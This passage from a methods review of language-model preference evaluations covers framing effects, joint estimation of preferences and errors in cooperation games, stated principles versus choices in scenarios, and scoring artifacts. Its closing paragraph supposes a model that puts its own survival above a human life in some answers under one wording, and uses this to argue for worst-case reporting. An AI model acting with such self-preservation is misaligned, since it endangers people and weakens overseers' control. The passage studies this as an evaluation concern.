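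Adding a frame can remove rankings but never create them, so a researcher who tries enough frames may be left with very few. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices made by someone who misperceived the options. In their example, a person picks x when hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person may have misread the description, so the choice of x is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions like these and contradicts choices made under sound ones.

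In the gift problem, this would justify discarding an answer if the researcher has separate evidence that the model left out the gift, such as a wrong total when asked how much it would have under each option. A different answer under the other frame isn't enough, because it doesn't show which answer is wrong. Researchers should also decide in advance what justifies discarding an answer, or they could drop whichever frame gives a result they don't like.

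Keeping only the consistent answers can give a biased picture of the rest. Suppose a model takes the sure option in both frames on 40 of 100 problems, gambles in both on 10 and switches on 50. It takes the sure option on 80% of the problems where it is consistent. Its preferences on the other 50 are unknown, so the share of all 100 problems on which it prefers the sure option could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* makes the more general point that people's choices can reveal the preferences of those who choose consistently, but extending the result to everyone requires knowing how preferences are related to sensitivity to the frame.

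### Estimating preferences and errors together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate what a model values from how well it acts on those values. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round. In one game, players contributed to a public good. In another, they risked a loss if their joint contributions were too low. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

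The utility function gives weights to the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the difference between the two and the effect on the environment. Leaving out planning ahead and the habit of repeating earlier moves, the probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)) + ε/11,

where Q(a) is the expected utility of the action, β is how closely choices follow utility, and ε is how often the model picks at random among the 11 actions. The researchers estimated the weights and the error terms together. This predicted new choices better than assuming that the model always picks the best action.

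The researchers also estimated preferences from 15 one-off tasks, ten established and five new, such as dividing money or choosing between a payment and an environmental benefit. In these tasks, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, and they also gave the environment less weight than in the tasks. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences estimated from the tasks predicted, so short-sighted planning can't fully explain the difference.

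Preference estimates from one game predicted choices in the others. When the researchers instructed the models to hold particular values, these estimates usually predicted the models' actions at least as accurately as assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. This supports the view that the choices reflect an underlying preference, measured with error, at least among games with similar payoffs. The disagreement between the games and the one-off tasks is closer to a failure of procedure invariance, because the task changed as well as the description.

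Abels and colleagues used one description of each game and one wording of each set of instructions, and they say sensitivity to wording remains untested. They also say their method can't guarantee a unique split between preferences and errors. For example, a small contribution might come from caring little about the partner or from failing to think ahead. Researchers could refit the estimated weights on redescribed games to see whether they change, much as Dong and colleagues compared predictions across stories.

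### Stated principles and choices in context

Some evaluations ask a model for a general principle, then check whether its choices follow it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about principles, with ten paraphrases of each, and several concrete scenarios to go with every question. For each principle, they measured

D = |share following it in the scenarios − share endorsing it in general|.

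The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in the prompt can often reverse a model's preference.

But many of the changes aren't minor. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios involves sacrificing two. Another is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. Its scenario casts the model as Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between two women. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself.

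Forcing the model to choose an answer creates another problem. One general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles. In the scenarios, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse or an engineer with "she" or "he". A model that avoided stereotypes by picking at random would still match the stereotype half the time. If the scoring counted those answers as departures from the principle, D would be 0.5.

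D also can't be negative, so noise raises it. If a model's answers were coin tosses, ten general and ten in context, D would average about 0.18 even though nothing had changed. The study therefore shows that a model's general statement is a poor guide to its choice in a particular case, but not that equivalent wordings produce different choices.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. The usual scoring for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, and rules for open questions may look for an exact phrase. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected, so the researchers also had another language model judge whether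 each written answer matched the correct one.

On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average rank correlation between the orderings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. When people checked a sample from all six benchmarks, 27% of questions had answers that were correct under some versions of the instructions and wrong under others.

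The criticism applies to forced choices when researchers read the probabilities of A and B instead of the written answer. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B put nearly a quarter of its probability on something other than the letters in the menu. A judge could identify the choice in a longer answer or recognise a refusal.

Better scoring can't remove a framing gap when the model clearly writes A in one frame and B in the other. Hua and colleagues also used questions with correct answers, which a capable model tends to give however the prompt is worded, but a choice between a sure sum and a gamble of equal expected value has no correct answer. Their templates also changed the instructions, while a gain or loss frame changes how the prompt describes the options.

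### What an evaluation should report

Suppose an evaluation measures caution with a single choice between a sure option and a gamble, and poses that choice to two models 100 times in each frame. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that each answer is independent.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option, gain frame | 90% | 75% |
| Sure option, loss frame | 40% | 65% |
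| Average of the two frames | 65% | 70% |
| Framing gap | 50 points | 10 points |
| Same-frame disagreement | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Change rate between frames | 58.0% | 42.5% |

With only the gain frame, K looks more cautious than L by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10. With only the loss frame, L looks more cautious by 25 points, with a margin of about 13. Both results are statistically significant, so more trials with the same frame would only make the researcher more confident in one of two opposite conclusions. K's lead in the loss frame is its lead in the gain frame minus the amount by which K's framing gap exceeds L's, here 15 − (50 − 10) = −25. The ranking reverses whenever that amount is larger than K's lead in the gain frame.

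Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment had a similar result. Without cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth of six models in how often it made the safe choice under gain wording, though it was only 3 points behind the leaders. Under loss wording it ranked first, 11 points ahead of the next model.

Averaging across wordings doesn't produce a neutral ranking either. L ranks first when half the prompts use each wording, but K would rank first if more than 62.5% used gain wording. An average is useful only if its mix of wordings matches the mix the model will receive in practice, and researchers should report the mix they used.

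In the last two rows of the table, L's answers differ between frames barely more often than within a frame, so most of its changes are noise. K's answers differ much more often between frames than within one. The evaluation therefore supports three conclusions, none of which the averages alone would support: L usually takes the sure option in both frames, K's choice depends heavily on the wording, and neither model is more cautious in general.

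A report on stated choices should include the full text of several equivalent wordings, the result for each, and how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Every model should be tested on the same set of wordings, because the gap between the highest and lowest results tends to grow as wordings are added. Researchers should also count refusals and run a version that allows "no preference", since forcing an answer can make indifference look like a firm choice.

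Which number matters most depends on the claim. A comparison between two models should hold in every frame, or the report should say where it fails. For a claim that a model never puts its own survival above a human life, the worst frame matters more than the average. If a model puts its survival first in none of its answers in four frames but in 20% of them in a fifth, the average is only 4%. Someone using the fifth frame would still get such an answer about one time in five.
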